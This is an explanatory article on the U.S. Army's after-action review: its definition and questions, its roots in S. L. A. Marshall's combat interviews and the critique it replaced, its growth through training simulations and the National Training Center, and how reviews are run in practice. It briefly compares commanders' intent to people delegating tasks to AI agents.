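# After-action reviews, structured debriefing and shared understanding

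## What is an after-action review?

An after-action review (AAR) is a guided discussion in which the people who carried out a task compare what they intended with what happened, work out why the two differed, and decide what to keep and what to change. The U.S. Army developed the practice for its training exercises in the mid-1970s and now uses it after real operations as well. Fighter pilots, hospital teams and companies hold similar reviews, often called "debriefs", the general term for any structured review of a specific event by those involved. In controlled studies, people and teams who debrief perform better afterward, on average, than those who do not.

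Reviews vary widely in scale. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) gives the example of a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post. The squad leader gathers the soldiers on the spot, uses pinecones to represent them, and takes them through the fight from start to finish. For a formal review, leaders begin planning six to eight weeks before the exercise, inspect and select a site, and arrange for terrain models and enlarged maps. Participants answer much the same questions in both kinds of review.

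### The Army's definition and its questions

Most later accounts repeat the definition that the Army published in Training Circular 25-20 in 1993. It describes an after-action review as a "professional discussion of an event, focused on performance standards", through which soldiers "discover for themselves" what happened, why it happened, and how to keep up their strengths and correct their weaknesses. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, observe that formal discussions of the subject rarely begin without this definition, but that in practice people sometimes overlook the words "discover for themselves". Those words mean that the soldiers, not an instructor, produce the account.

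Soldiers measure their performance against the Army's standards, which can be exact. One example in Garvin's (2000) *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* is to hit an enemy tank moving at 20 miles per hour, at 2,000 yards, at night and over uneven ground, four times out of five. With a standard like that, the group has little room to argue about whether it succeeded.

In plain words, the participants work through four questions:

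- What did we intend to do?
- What happened?
- Why did it happen that way?
- What should we sustain next time, and what should we improve?

The Army and its researchers have not always divided the discussion in the same way. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history and analysis written for the Army's behavioural research institute, lists only three questions because it treats the plan as something the discussion leader goes over at the start. The U.S. Army's 2013 guide divides the discussion into four parts, but the third is to determine what was right or wrong with what happened, which is slightly different from explaining it. A unit can agree that something went wrong and move straight to a remedy without finding the cause, although the Army does name discovering causes among the purposes of the discussion.

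### A late tank platoon

Morrison and Meliza illustrate the process with a fictional tank company. One platoon fails to provide covering fire for another, which the enemy then forces across an open area and destroys. Afterward, the company reviews the exercise.

The company discusses the plan before the loss. Its members establish that the plan contained an implied task, one it depended on but did not state outright. The covering platoon had to hold a position from which it could see the enemy and fire if the other platoon came under attack. Until the company has settled this, nobody can say what the covering platoon failed to do, because its leader might have thought the job was to reach a point on the map. Garvin notes that many groups outside the Army skip this step and begin with diagnosis, then argue endlessly because they never agreed on the standard.

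As the company reconstructs events, it learns that the covering platoon reached its position late. The crews who crossed the open ground would have known only that no supporting fire came. The covering platoon knew when it arrived, but not necessarily what was happening to the others. Once both groups have spoken, the company can see the loss as a failure of timing between two units, though it might first have looked like a failure by the platoon that the enemy destroyed.

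Morrison and Meliza do not say why the platoon in their vignette was late, but elsewhere they describe a display, developed for the Army's networked tank simulators, that shows a unit's movement, firing and radio messages on a timeline. Such a display might show that a unit was late because it made many long halts. Garvin tells of a sergeant in Haiti who came back several hours late from driving soldiers to the beach because a truck had stuck in the sand. The cause identified in the brief review was that the sergeant had not packed a tow bar. In another of Garvin's examples, a commander planned to coordinate artillery attacks with two other battalions but never told them. Long halts call for practice in movement, and a missing tow bar calls for a packing list, but neither remedy would have helped the commander who did not share the plan.

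For the next exercise, the tank company may list several ways to coordinate covering fire with movement and adopt one or more. For example, the exposed platoon could wait for a radio message that the covering platoon is in position. This would work whatever made the covering platoon late, so the company in the vignette can make a sensible decision without fully diagnosing the delay. But it wouldn't make the covering platoon arrive any sooner, and in another battle the delay itself might cause a defeat.

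The vignette contains nothing for the company to sustain. Garvin reports that groups find it surprisingly hard to identify what to sustain, because when a unit meets its standard there is little variation to examine and few clues to what produced the good result. A unit that wants to repeat a success still has to work out what caused it.

### Why the participants do not already know

Soldiers need a meeting to learn what they have just done because, according to Morrison and Meliza, the confusion and stress of battle hide the links between what individuals did, what their weapons did and how the mission ended. Even the trainers who control an exercise may not be able to say immediately how the unit performed. A facilitator quoted by Garvin tells units that the highest-ranking officer does not see everything, and that the review is that officer's chance to hear from the lowest-ranking soldier.

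For this reason the U.S. Army tells leaders to collect as many viewpoints as they can, including those of riflemen, squad leaders and the opposing force, the soldiers who play the enemy. Morrison and Meliza point out that the opposing force also knows how many casualties it inflicted and suffered, which the unit in training normally does not. People under stress also recall fast-moving events differently, so where possible the group checks its recollections against ground truth, a record that does not depend on anyone's memory, such as laser data on hits and misses or video of the vehicles.

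A facilitator guides the discussion by asking questions and does not deliver a verdict. In Army training, the facilitator is typically a trainer from outside the unit who observed the exercise. Morrison and Meliza stress that the unit's members must still reach their own conclusions.

Even with perfect information about events, the person who gives an order and the person who receives it can understand it differently. Armies try to reduce such misunderstandings with the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. In *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), the Canadian infantry officer Matthew Rolls complains that many of these statements are poor. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who examined statements from units at the U.S. Army's National Training Center in California. They ranged from 21 to 484 words,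 and only 19% included the purpose of the mission.

Rolls also recounts an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, a professor of behavioural science and leadership at West Point, the Army's officer academy. Battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a training scenario and issued them to their company commanders, who briefed their own plans back. Shattuck then gave the company commanders a report that changed the situation, and compared their responses with the ones their battalion commanders had expected. Only 11 of 32 (34%) matched. The battalion commanders accepted 17, but this stricter count excludes three cases where the company commander reached the right decision by misreading the situation and three where the decision was substantially different. The sample was small, with four battalions working through the problem in garrison.

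The result is relevant to reviews because the company commanders had explained their plans to their superiors before the situation changed, yet the misunderstandings remained. Two people can agree on a plan and still disagree about its purpose, and the disagreement may stay hidden until events depart from the plan. Rolls concludes that armies should drop the separate paragraph on intent and put a clear purpose in the mission statement. That might make orders easier to read, but a commander still would not know whether subordinates had understood them.

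The same difficulty arises when people delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with limited supervision. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. Like a commander, a principal may see little of the work and cannot be sure that the agent understood the instruction as intended, so some form of review might help there too.

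A well-coordinated team has what psychologists call a shared mental model, which is overlapping knowledge of the task, the roles and one another that lets members predict what the others will do. In the tank vignette, the exposed platoon would have been relying on a wrong prediction that it would have covering fire. Morrison and Meliza argue that a review helps because each participant hears how the event looked to the others and so builds a fuller picture of it. They base this argument on research on learning and memory, and do not offer measurements of teams before and after a review. The argument does fit the Army's aim. In the preface to the 1993 circular, reproduced in the Gurteen Knowledge Community's *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews*, the Army asks for a discussion so open and detailed that everyone will understand what did and did not occur, and why.

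### What counts as a debrief

Many activities resemble an after-action review without being one, so researchers who wanted to compare debriefs across armies, hospitals and classrooms needed a clear definition. They chose four elements and included only activities that had all of them.

| Element | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Active self-learning | Participants work out at least some of the lessons themselves | A coach or instructor telling people how to improve |
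| Developmental intent | The main purpose is to learn, without punishment | Performance appraisals; learning that happens by accident |
| Specific events | The discussion concerns a particular task or episode | General talk about a person's or team's strengths and weaknesses |
| Several information sources | More than one participant contributes, or one participant plus an observer or a recording | A private diary or solitary reflection |

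The tank company's discussion meets all four conditions. If the exercise leader had instead told the covering platoon that it was late and that its lateness cost the company a platoon, the facts would have been the same, but the soldiers would have been listening to a critique, the lecture on errors that the U.S. Army used before it adopted the review. The Army objects to critiques because they usually give one viewpoint and because a climate of fault-finding stops people from speaking openly. In this case, a leader who already had a verdict would have had less reason to ask what the order had meant to the platoon that received it.

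An after-action review differs from a performance appraisal because it is meant to help people improve. When people expect a judgement that could be used against them, they tend to defend themselves and share less information. According to Garvin, the Army therefore keeps mistakes that soldiers admit in a review out of their personnel evaluations and forbids reprisals. Reviews do still inform evaluations of training and of the unit. The U.S. Army calls the review a primary tool for evaluating training and assessing proficiency in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), its announcement of a new circular on the subject, and Morrison and Meliza likewise expect the commander to draw on it when assessing the unit. This is compatible with keeping reviews separate from appraisals as long as the commander uses them to decide what the unit should practise next, and soldiers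 trust that they won't be used to grade individuals.

People also confuse the review with the after-action report, partly because the names are similar. In the U.S. Marine Corps, the leader or evaluator writes the report after the review and includes evaluation results and details from the discussion. The report can pass lessons on to people who were absent, whereas the review lets participants correct one another's accounts while they are still together. Salter and Klein reproduce a comparison from the business literature in which the typical end-of-project review produces a report with recommendations, while the Army's produces a plan that the participants will carry out themselves.

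Counsellors also use the word "debriefing" for sessions they hold after a traumatic event. These sessions are meant to address the distress of the people involved, not to improve how they perform a task, so we can learn little about the effects of one kind of session from evidence about the other.

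## Where did the Army's after-action review come from?

The U.S. Army's behavioural research institute developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help units learn from a new, more realistic kind of mock battle. Its researchers borrowed from the group interviews that the military historian S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers during the Second World War. They also wanted to replace the critique, in which an umpire told a unit how it had performed.

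### Marshall's interviews after combat

Marshall was a Detroit newspaperman who joined the Army's history section during the war. In November 1943 he was on Makin, an island in the Pacific, when a forward American unit fought off a Japanese night counterattack. By morning nobody could say how the parts of the fight fitted together. In a passage reproduced in American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot*, Marshall recalled that the commanders knew little except that their men had behaved well, and that rumour was already replacing fact. He had struggled to reconstruct battles from official records, so he had the commanders assemble the survivors and questioned them together for several hours a day. After four days he believed he had recovered every fact of the fight.

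In *How the Truth of Battle Is Found*, the first chapter of his book *Island Victory*, Marshall argued that more witnesses made the record more complete and accurate, because everyone present could check the memory of any one speaker. He thought it best to assemble the whole company and let every man speak in front of the others. According to *Blow by blow*, a review of the book, the interviewer ignored rank and asked who had first made contact with the enemy. Then, with a map, he took the soldiers through what happened next, including where they stood, how they moved and what they thought they saw or heard.

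Marshall went to Europe in 1944, and by the end of the war he and his fellow historians had held more than 2,000 interviews there, according to Morrison and Meliza. They could not always reach the soldiers quickly. Chambers (2003) points out in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* that Marshall began interviewing the next day at Makin, but did not interview the troops who had landed in Normandy until several weeks afterward.

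Chambers also recorded an eyewitness account of the method. In April 1953 Frank Brennan, a young lieutenant, escorted Marshall to the front in Korea, where Marshall talked to men who had been fighting within the past day. About half a dozen tired soldiers sat in a sandbag bunker for an hour or two. Marshall promised not to use their names, asked where they had been and what they had seen, and tried to fit one man's answer to another's. He took few notes. Brennan asked him whether the men were telling him what they thought a general wanted to hear, and Marshall answered that it was the best they could do.

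The after-action review shares much of this, including the open questions, the promise that nobody would suffer for an honest answer, and the pooling of partial views. But Marshall wanted a record of the battle. He did not ask the soldiers to compare events with the plan or decide what they would do differently, and he drew the lessons himself. No officers were present at the interviews Brennan attended, so a platoon leader would not have heard what the platoon told Marshall.

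### How far can Marshall be trusted?

Morrison and Meliza credit Marshall's interviews with giving the Army a way to obtain "objective and reliable information on combat performance". Many historians would hesitate to describe his work that way. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he asserted that, on average, no more than 15% of the men in an infantry company fired at the enemy during an engagement, and that only one in four did so even in the most aggressive companies. He said the finding came from interviews with about 400 companies.

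Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, thought this absurd and set out to find the source of the numbers. He turned to Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college, who published his own investigation in December 1988. According to American Heritage, Spiller found that the 400 companies Marshall said he had interviewed became 603 in his lectures and "something over 500" by 1957. Marshall had also said that he needed two to four days with a company to cover one day of combat. Spiller calculated that at that rate Marshall would have finished the 400th interview in the autumn of 1946, at about the time he was writing the book. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations he would have needed, and John Westover, the assistant who travelled across Europe with him, could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that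 Marshall appeared to have invented the systematic data. Chambers thinks the figure was probably a guess. Brennan remembered the subject of firing coming up in Korea, but only incidentally.

Westover's reply in American Heritage, *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*, defends Marshall but abandons the statistic. Westover estimated that Marshall conducted perhaps a hundred interviews in the war and read scores more by other historians. He wrote that Marshall of course had not asked soldiers whether they fired, because their answers would have been about as accurate as those of schoolchildren asked whether they had brushed their teeth. In his view, the interviewer's job was to stand back while the soldiers reconstructed the event. Westover still believed, from what he had seen in Africa and Italy, that many American soldiers were not aggressive.

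Spiller tells of an American lieutenant who acted on this falsely precise figure in Vietnam in 1971. He jumped up in the middle of an ambush and emptied his rifle because his instructors had taught him that only a quarter of troops fire and that he must set an example.

These criticisms discredit the ratio and cast doubt on Marshall's claims about how much interviewing he did. They do not undermine the total of 2,000 in the same way, because it covers the work of all the historians in Europe. But they leave it unclear how often anyone there repeated Marshall's approach at Makin, where a whole unit was present for days. Spiller found no evidence that Marshall interviewed entire companies in Europe and suspected that some of the groups were no bigger than a squad.

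Makin offers some support for the idea that soldiers can reconstruct a fight accurately in this way. The Army's published history of the battle, which two colleagues edited from Marshall's manuscript, describes green troops firing far too much. An engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and men began firing at bushes. He then admitted that he had only heard shooting, but the men kept firing despite shouted orders to stop. Marshall's later thesis about soldiers who would not fire is hard to reconcile with this account of Makin, the only battle he is known to have studied using his full method.

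Soldiers' memories had limits, though. Forrest Pogue, another of the Army's wartime interviewers, describes them in a foreword to Hoffman and Hoffman's *Archives of Memory* (1990). Most soldiers said they had been too busy staying alive to check their watches. Some veterans asked the historian when they were supposed to have attacked, then gave that as the time they attacked. Pogue and his colleagues learned to ask how long after the main artillery barrage an attack had started, and to take the time of the barrage from the artillery's own records. A company trying to find out why one of its platoons arrived late would have the same trouble if it relied only on its members' memories.

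### The umpire's critique

Before the 1970s, an umpire had to decide who would have been killed in a training exercise. *The Secret of Future Victories* (Gorman, 1992) lists photographs of the Army's large manoeuvres of 1941 in which umpires use flags to halt troops while a gun crew engages an advancing tank, or to declare a stand-off between groups of infantry. Another shows soldiers manning a "heavy machine gun" made from a pine log.

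Morrison and Meliza describe how an umpire judged an assault on a defended position by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting had stopped, the senior umpire announced an estimated result and gave an often negative lecture on the unit's tactics. Soldiers who believed they had won had no way to show it, and they resented and resisted the criticism. By the early 1970s, a consensus was forming in the Army that these critiques got in the way of improvement.

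Morrison and Meliza set the critique beside the review that replaced it:

| Feature of the session | Umpire's critique | After-action review |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' part | Passive audience | Active participants in a discussion |
| Main topic | Errors committed | Sequence of events |
| Communication | One-way, from the leader | Two-way |
| Atmosphere | Defensive | Open to suggestion |
| Style of instruction | Traditional lecture | Guided discovery |
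| Who explains why it happened | Exercise leader and controllers | Participants and the opposing force, as well as leaders and controllers |
| How they establish what happened | Subjective judgement | Objective indicators of performance |

They single out the last row as a critical difference. The Army institute that published their history had also designed the review, and the table compares a good review with a bad critique. Real sessions could fall anywhere between the two. Better data could not fix the other faults by itself, since an officer with an accurate list of casualties can still lecture from it. Bosley, Onoszko and colleagues (1979), in *Improved Tactical Engagement Simulation Training Techniques*, warned that review leaders "left on their own" would often go back to the critique they knew, and wrote their guide partly to counter that habit.

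### Numbered helmets, telescopes and lasers

In 1971 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff, directed a board of officers to find better ways to train units. The board was interested in lasers that could simulate gunfire, with detectors to register the hits. But developing such a system and issuing it to troops would take at least 12 years, so the board asked the research institute for something quicker.

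The institute began work in 1972 and a year later fielded its first product, SCOPES (Squad Combat Operations Exercises, Simulation), for small units of infantry on foot. Every soldier wore a numbered helmet and had a six-power telescope mounted on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, a soldier had to see him well enough to read his number, then fire a blank and report the number to a controller. That controller passed it to a controller on the other side, who declared the man a casualty. A second system, REALTRAIN, extended the idea to tanks, anti-tank weapons and mixed forces, and the Army's Armor School published a training circular for it in 1975.

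With these systems, trainers no longer had to guess how an assault would have ended. The two sides fought without a script, and the outcome depended on who had seen and shot whom. Morrison and Meliza report that in early trials, before anyone had designed a procedure, the participants met spontaneously to find out what had happened to them. The institute's researchers then built the after-action review around that kind of discussion and modeled it on Marshall's interviews.

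Marshall could question only the survivors on one side of a battle. After a REALTRAIN mock battle, the "casualties" could describe how the enemy had caught them, and the enemy could confirm it. Bosley and colleagues thought the opposing side's perspective might be the most important thing the review offered. They also cautioned leaders that two groups who had just fought each other would not tolerate being told what had "really happened".

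The institute evaluated SCOPES and REALTRAIN in a series of studies in the later 1970s and found that they taught tactical skills effectively and motivated soldiers. The Army quickly adopted both, but none of the studies tested the review separately from the rest of the package. Soldiers who trained with REALTRAIN also got free play, credible casualties and an opponent who was trying to beat them, and any of these might explain why they learned more. In its foreword to the 1979 guide, the institute said the most important feature was probably the competition, which gave soldiers a reason to learn. The Army therefore adopted the review as part of a training method that worked, without knowing how much the discussion contributed.

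The laser system, MILES (Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System), arrived in 1980 and came into general use around the middle of the decade. It recorded hits and misses more accurately than a soldier reading numbers through a telescope, gave participants the results sooner, and needed far fewer controllers.

### The National Training Center

The after-action review predates the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, although popular histories often connect the two. Garvin, for example, dates the first reviews to the mid-1970s but says the Army originally designed them to capture lessons from the Center's simulated battles. Chapman (1992), in *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center*, traces the concept to 1976, when General Paul Gorman was in charge of training at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command.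 The Army established the Center in October 1980, and the first battalions trained there a year later. By January 1979, when Bosley and colleagues finished their guide, the manuals for SCOPES and REALTRAIN already contained sections on the after-action review, and the Army had sent its units a videotape showing how to hold one.

The exact date of the first review is less certain. The mid-1970s date comes from the institute that invented the procedure, but the earliest descriptions that Morrison and Meliza cite appeared in 1979. Either way, the institute already had a working procedure to adapt for the Center, and it published a guidebook for reviews there in 1982.

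The Center gave the review much better material. Its planners worried that the Warsaw Pact had more troops and roughly equal technology, so American units would have to make up the difference through training. They also worried that bases at home had too little room for realistic battles and no objective way to judge them. At Fort Irwin a battalion could fight across open desert against a larger force trained in Soviet-style tactics, some of it in vehicles altered to look like Soviet tanks. This opposing force began work in January 1982, and the few battalions that came earlier had to split into two sides and fight each other. That may be why Morrison and Meliza date the first force-on-force manoeuvres there to 1982.

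Instruments tracked the vehicles and the laser hits. Observer-controllers, experienced soldiers who followed the unit through the exercise, led the reviews. Garvin puts their number at roughly 600 for an exercise of 3,000 to 4,000 troops. Few other organisations could afford to observe their own work so closely. After the exercise, the unit's commander received a "take-home package" to help plan further training. The after-action review was the Center's main way of giving feedback, so every battalion that passed through learned the practice, and its reputation rose with the Center's.

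More data did not always make for a better review. In the 1980s the Army connected tank simulators in a network called SIMNET, which could report each vehicle's position, speed, fuel and ammunition almost continuously. Its designers wanted no instructors or umpires, and at first provided no tools for summarising the data. Trainers could replay a battle, but they might have to watch for 15 minutes to discover that only two of a platoon's four tanks had fired, which a table would have shown at a glance. The institute started work on a system to produce such tables in 1990. That system could not prepare its displays while it was still recording, so the displays were regularly not ready within the 10 to 20 minutes that trainers considered an acceptable wait. A successor could have them ready by the end of the exercise.

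### From the desert to the rest of the Army

Line officers were slow to accept the review. According to Garvin, the Army's chief of staff estimated that acceptance took a decade. Officers who had built careers on giving critiques were now supposed to listen while subordinates discussed what had gone wrong. At their home bases, they had to do this without the Center's instruments or observers.

The Army also had trouble passing lessons on. A review teaches the people who attend it, but by the mid-1980s the Army still had no method of collecting what units learned at its expensive training centre. The invasion of Grenada in 1983 had shown that none of the services had a system for capturing lessons from combat either. *History of the Army's Lessons Learned System* gives these as the reasons the Army founded the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 1985. The new centre's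 first publications described tactics that had succeeded in the Mojave. It first sent a team to collect lessons from a real operation in December 1989, during the invasion of Panama.

Garvin identifies the Gulf War of 1991 as the turning point for the after-action review. Small groups of soldiers gathered without orders, in foxholes or around their vehicles, to go over their latest missions. Training officials cited by Chapman estimate that most of the troops in that war had trained at the National Training Center, so many of them would have known how reviews worked. A few years later, commanders built reviews into every phase of the operation in Haiti.

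Reviews in the field usually lacked lasers and neutral observers, so soldiers had to combine their recollections, much as Marshall's had. Garvin likens this to majority rule. The lack of lasers and observers mattered less when soldiers could easily see the results of their actions. Soldiers searching Haitian towns for hidden guns noticed in one review that local people feared the military police's German shepherds, so they put the dogs at the front in the next town. After another review they put a woman visibly in command of a unit, hoping that local women would cooperate, and after a third they searched house to house instead of confronting people in the street. They collected more guns, but each change came in a different place, and they could not be sure which had made the difference.

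The first unit in Haiti reviewed almost everything it did and wrote up its successful practices as "cookbook recipes". The Center for Army Lessons Learned and the National Training Center then used many of these to prepare the units that followed.

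## How is an after-action review run, and why in that way?

Leaders start planning an after-action review before the exercise begins. The U.S. Army's 2013 guide divides the process into planning, preparing, holding the discussion and following up. When planning, the commander chooses which tasks the unit will review, at which points it will pause to review them, who will observe and who will guide the discussion. The unit might pause just after it receives its orders, reaches a new position or takes an objective.

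The Army suggests that a review last 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, about an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion or larger unit. It also tells commanders that training to standard matters more than keeping to the schedule. Everyone in a squad or platoon attends. In a company or larger unit, some soldiers may have to carry on with other work, so sometimes only the commanders, leaders and other key participants attend.

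### Collecting the evidence

Observers write down what they see and hear, with times, places and names, so that they can later merge their notes into one account. The best position is wherever they can watch the critical tasks, which need not be beside the unit's leader. They wear camouflage and keep under cover so that they don't give the unit away. If commanders must choose between an observer's experience and rank, the U.S. Army advises them to choose experience. For example, a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant makes a better observer of a tank platoon than a more senior sergeant who has not.

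Garvin reports that trainers at the National Training Center check the observers' accounts against instruments and tapes. An audio recording shows exactly when a unit sent a radio message and what it contained, so it could settle whether the late tank platoon had ever reported its delay. The Army wants this ground truth because a group that cannot agree on the facts may never get to the causes. Many facilitators anticipate these disputes and have the relevant tape ready. In the field there may be no tape, and Garvin advises participants to agree on a way to settle disagreements so that the discussion doesn't stall.

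Because memories fade, Garvin recommends holding the review on the same day if possible, although the facilitator needs a little time to sort the evidence. If the exercise is still going on, a quick review also lets the unit try out its ideas in the next phase. A review at the very end is too late for that, and the soldiers may not be paying attention. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, most members of a team were distracted by the time of the final review. The site also describes a proposal to hold the main review two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the exercise, so that the team can make changes and get used to them before it finishes.

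### Restating the plan

If they can, leaders hold the review where soldiers can see the ground they fought over. Soldiers make themselves comfortable by taking off their helmets, getting coffee or water, and sitting with their backs to the sun. The facilitator then explains that anyone with an observation or question that might help the unit has to speak up, that soldiers may disagree respectfully, and that nobody has all the answers, whatever their rank. Rank still applies during the review, but the facilitator tries to keep it from deciding whose account counts, because a driver may have seen something that the commander missed.

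Next, the commander restates the mission, the intent and the outline of the plan, using a map or whatever else is available. The U.S. Army also suggests having subordinate leaders do this, which seems a better test of whether the group understood the plan. When commanders explain their own orders, the group learns what they meant, but not what anyone else understood. Salter and Klein noticed the same problem further down the ranks, writing that asking the platoon leader to describe the mission guaranteed the right answer, whereas a driver might say something quite different.

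In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force then explains the enemy's plan on the same map, so everyone can see how the two plans interacted. The Army considers the enemy's view critical to understanding why a unit succeeded or failed. For example, a platoon might believe it won because its attack was well timed, when it actually won because the enemy was guarding a different road.

### Agreeing on what happened

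With both plans on the map, the facilitator takes the group through events, usually in order because soldiers recall them more easily that way. The group discusses what the unit did before either side detected the other, how it reported first contact, how it reacted, any change to its orders, and the fight itself. Staff officers may prefer to go through functions such as intelligence one at a time, and a group that is short of time may cover only the key events.

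The U.S. Army tells facilitators not to ask yes-or-no questions. An open question lets soldiers talk about whatever seemed significant to them and is much less likely to put them on the defensive. If the facilitator in the tank company's review had asked whether the covering platoon was late, the platoon leader could only have admitted it. Asking the leader to talk the group through the move might have brought out the reason for the delay.

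The Army also wants the questions to be "leading", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers discover the lessons for themselves. A facilitator who has already studied the laser data can steer a unit to a conclusion by choosing what to ask. But a unit left to itself might pass over its worst mistake, and the Army expects the facilitator to prevent that. Army experts cited by Garvin suggest that participants should do as much as 75% of the talking.

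Most Army experts also prefer a facilitator from outside the unit, or at least someone with less at stake than its commander. Squads and other small groups who work closely together can manage with their own leader, but one officer told Garvin that in larger units the person in charge is too often intimidating. A commander who runs the meeting can steer it toward problems and solutions he or she already has in mind, and soldiers may then conclude that the review is for the commander's benefit. Leaders who take part in a fight also cannot watch all of it.

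### Finding causes and choosing remedies

Army guidelines give a quarter of the review to the plan and the facts, a quarter to causes, and half to what the unit will do next. In a one-hour review, a company therefore has 15 minutes to establish what it intended and what happened. It could hardly do this unless someone had sorted the evidence beforehand.

To explain an event, the group proposes possible causes and then chooses among them, often with limited or conflicting evidence. The facilitator directs criticism away from individuals, for example by asking how the platoon could have escorted a convoy better instead of what its officer did wrong. Similarly, the U.S. Army advises soldiers to say "the platoon leader" instead of the lieutenant's name. This keeps attention on what the job required, which the next platoon leader will need to know. It can't conceal anyone's mistake, because everyone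 in the platoon knows who the leader is.

At the end the group lists what to sustain and what to improve, and a member writes both lists down. Soldiers discuss strengths so that the unit knows what to keep doing. If it discussed only faults, it might drop a good habit while correcting a bad one. Garvin adds that the group should concentrate on problems it can fix. A platoon may fairly complain that its battalion sends orders late, but it will gain more by asking how to prepare faster when that happens.

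The unit names someone to be responsible for each change. The facilitator sums up and then leaves so that the leaders and soldiers can talk in private. The unit should then retrain as soon as possible. If retraining has to wait, the U.S. Army insists that soldiers understand they did not meet the standard and will have to do the task again. If the unit's standing procedures are at fault, its leaders rewrite them.

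### The opposing force's cycle

The brigade that plays the enemy at the National Training Center has taken after-action reviews further than most of the units it fights. Darling, Parry and Moore (2005), in *Learning in the Thick of It*, describe how this brigade of 2,500 faced a new brigade of more than 4,000 each month and almost always won, although its opponents had more resources and better data. They attribute the brigade's success to its reviews, which are part of a cycle that begins before the fighting.

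The senior commander writes an order giving the task, its purpose, the commander's intent and the end state. Each subordinate commander then gives a "brief back", explaining aloud the mission as he or she understands it and the unit's part in it. Later that day or the next morning, the second-in-command runs a rehearsal, usually on a scale model of the battlefield with hills of sand and spray-painted roads. As he calls out each phase of the battle, the unit leaders step onto the model where they expect to be. They state their tasks, purposes, planned techniques and expected resources, and the group discusses what the enemy might do.

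By the time it fights, the brigade has predicted that certain actions in a certain situation will produce a certain result. The review compares that prediction with what happened. Units hold a review after each significant phase, so the brigade may hold dozens in a week, some of them ten-minute huddles around the hood of a vehicle. Members hear the same rules at almost every formal meeting, including "leave your stripes at the door". According to one of the brigade's leaders, the prospect of a review also improves planning, because subordinates know that any vagueness from their boss will come out later, so they press for clarity beforehand.

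In one battle the brigade had to defend caves full of munitions against a small, agile infantry unit. The attackers took the route the defenders least expected, the scouts were slow to report it, and much of the brigade's firepower arrived too late or not at all. The obvious lesson, to attack infantry before they got out of their trucks, was not much use until the scouts had worked out where to watch from and the staff had learned to turn the scouts' reports into artillery fire at night against a moving target. The brigade would then have to test whether it could find the infantry sooner and whether that changed the result. Its leaders assume that most lessons from a first review are incomplete or wrong, and don't count a lesson as learned until soldiers have changed what they do and seen it work.

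The brigade breaks some of the usual rules. The unit's second-in-command often leads its reviews instead of an outsider. At the end, the senior commander gives a personal assessment and picks out the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next battle. The subordinate units then hold their own reviews to plan how to apply them. Soldiers who review their work several times a week, under a commander who is expected to admit mistakes first, may need less protection from that commander's opinions.

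It is hard to tell how much the reviews contribute to the victories. The brigade fights on the same stretch of desert month after month, while its opponents are visitors. Joseph Moore, one of the three authors, also used to command it. Darling and colleagues point out that when the regular brigade went overseas, a National Guard unit took over its role and its reviews, and satisfied the Army that it was preparing troops well. They call this powerful evidence for the method, but the Guard unit had fought beside the regulars for ten years, so it had also learned the ground and the tactics.

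### Testing whether people understood the intent

Darling and colleagues give an example of a commander's order for an operation near Tiefort City. Each part of the order gives participants something different to check in the review.

| Part of the order | What the commander wants | What the review can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Seize key terrain near Tiefort City | Did we take the ground? |
| Purpose | Let the main effort, the force with the most important job, pass safely to the north | Did it get through safely, and did we help? |
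| Commander's intent | Find where the enemy is strongest, pin it there and send an assault force around its flank; if it is somewhere else, leaders must report where, and which flank is vulnerable | Who saw that the enemy was somewhere else, whom did they tell, and what did they do next? |
| End state | Hold the key terrain, with all enemy units defeated or cut off from supplies | Was this true when the fighting stopped? |

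A company might take the ground near Tiefort City on time and stay there, while the enemy, who was expected to defend the town, waits farther north and ambushes the main effort as it passes. The company would have completed its task, but the operation would have failed. Its commander may well have given a perfect brief back, since repeating "seize the key terrain" would not have revealed a misunderstanding about what the terrain was for.

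In the review, the facilitator could ask the company commander what the company was there to do. If the answer is "hold the town", the commander had not understood the purpose. If the answer is "protect the force going north", something else went wrong. Perhaps nobody in the company saw the enemy, or someone did and the report never reached headquarters. Radio recordings and vehicle tracks would help show which of these happened, but no instrument records what the commander thought the order meant, so the group needs the commander's own account.

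That account may be unreliable, because everyone now knows how the battle ended and the commander may sincerely misremember what the order seemed to mean beforehand. Notes from the brief back and the rehearsal reduce this risk by recording what each leader said in advance, but the plan discussed then may not have covered what actually happened. In Shattuck's experiment, most of the company commanders who had briefed their plans back still did not respond as expected once the situation changed. A brief back checks whether leaders understand the plan, while a review after the plan has broken down can show whether they understood enough to act without it.

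### What happened in forty real reviews

Army facilitators often depart from these rules. In 2006 the staff of the Joint Readiness Training Center, at Fort Polk in Louisiana, asked outsiders to examine how their observer-controllers were running reviews for platoons and companies. Salter and Klein's team watched six reviews in person and 34 on videotape, then compared them with one another and with the Army's standard, Training Circular 25-20, which had not changed since 1993.

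The facilitators knew the steps and wanted to help, and some ran superb reviews. But many talked too much and turned the discussion into the lecture it was meant to replace. Some answered their own questions because they could not bear the silence. Others always called on the platoon leader or first sergeant, and after a few minutes the rest of the soldiers mostly stopped taking part. Facilitators rarely invited the opposing force to a platoon's or company's review.

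Prepared slides caused many of the problems. One facilitator said the group would discuss handling detainees, learned that the unit had not taken any, and continued with the topic anyway. Another pressed an inspection checklist on soldiers who said they already had their own. These facilitators had chosen the topics in advance, so what the soldiers had done hardly affected the discussion.

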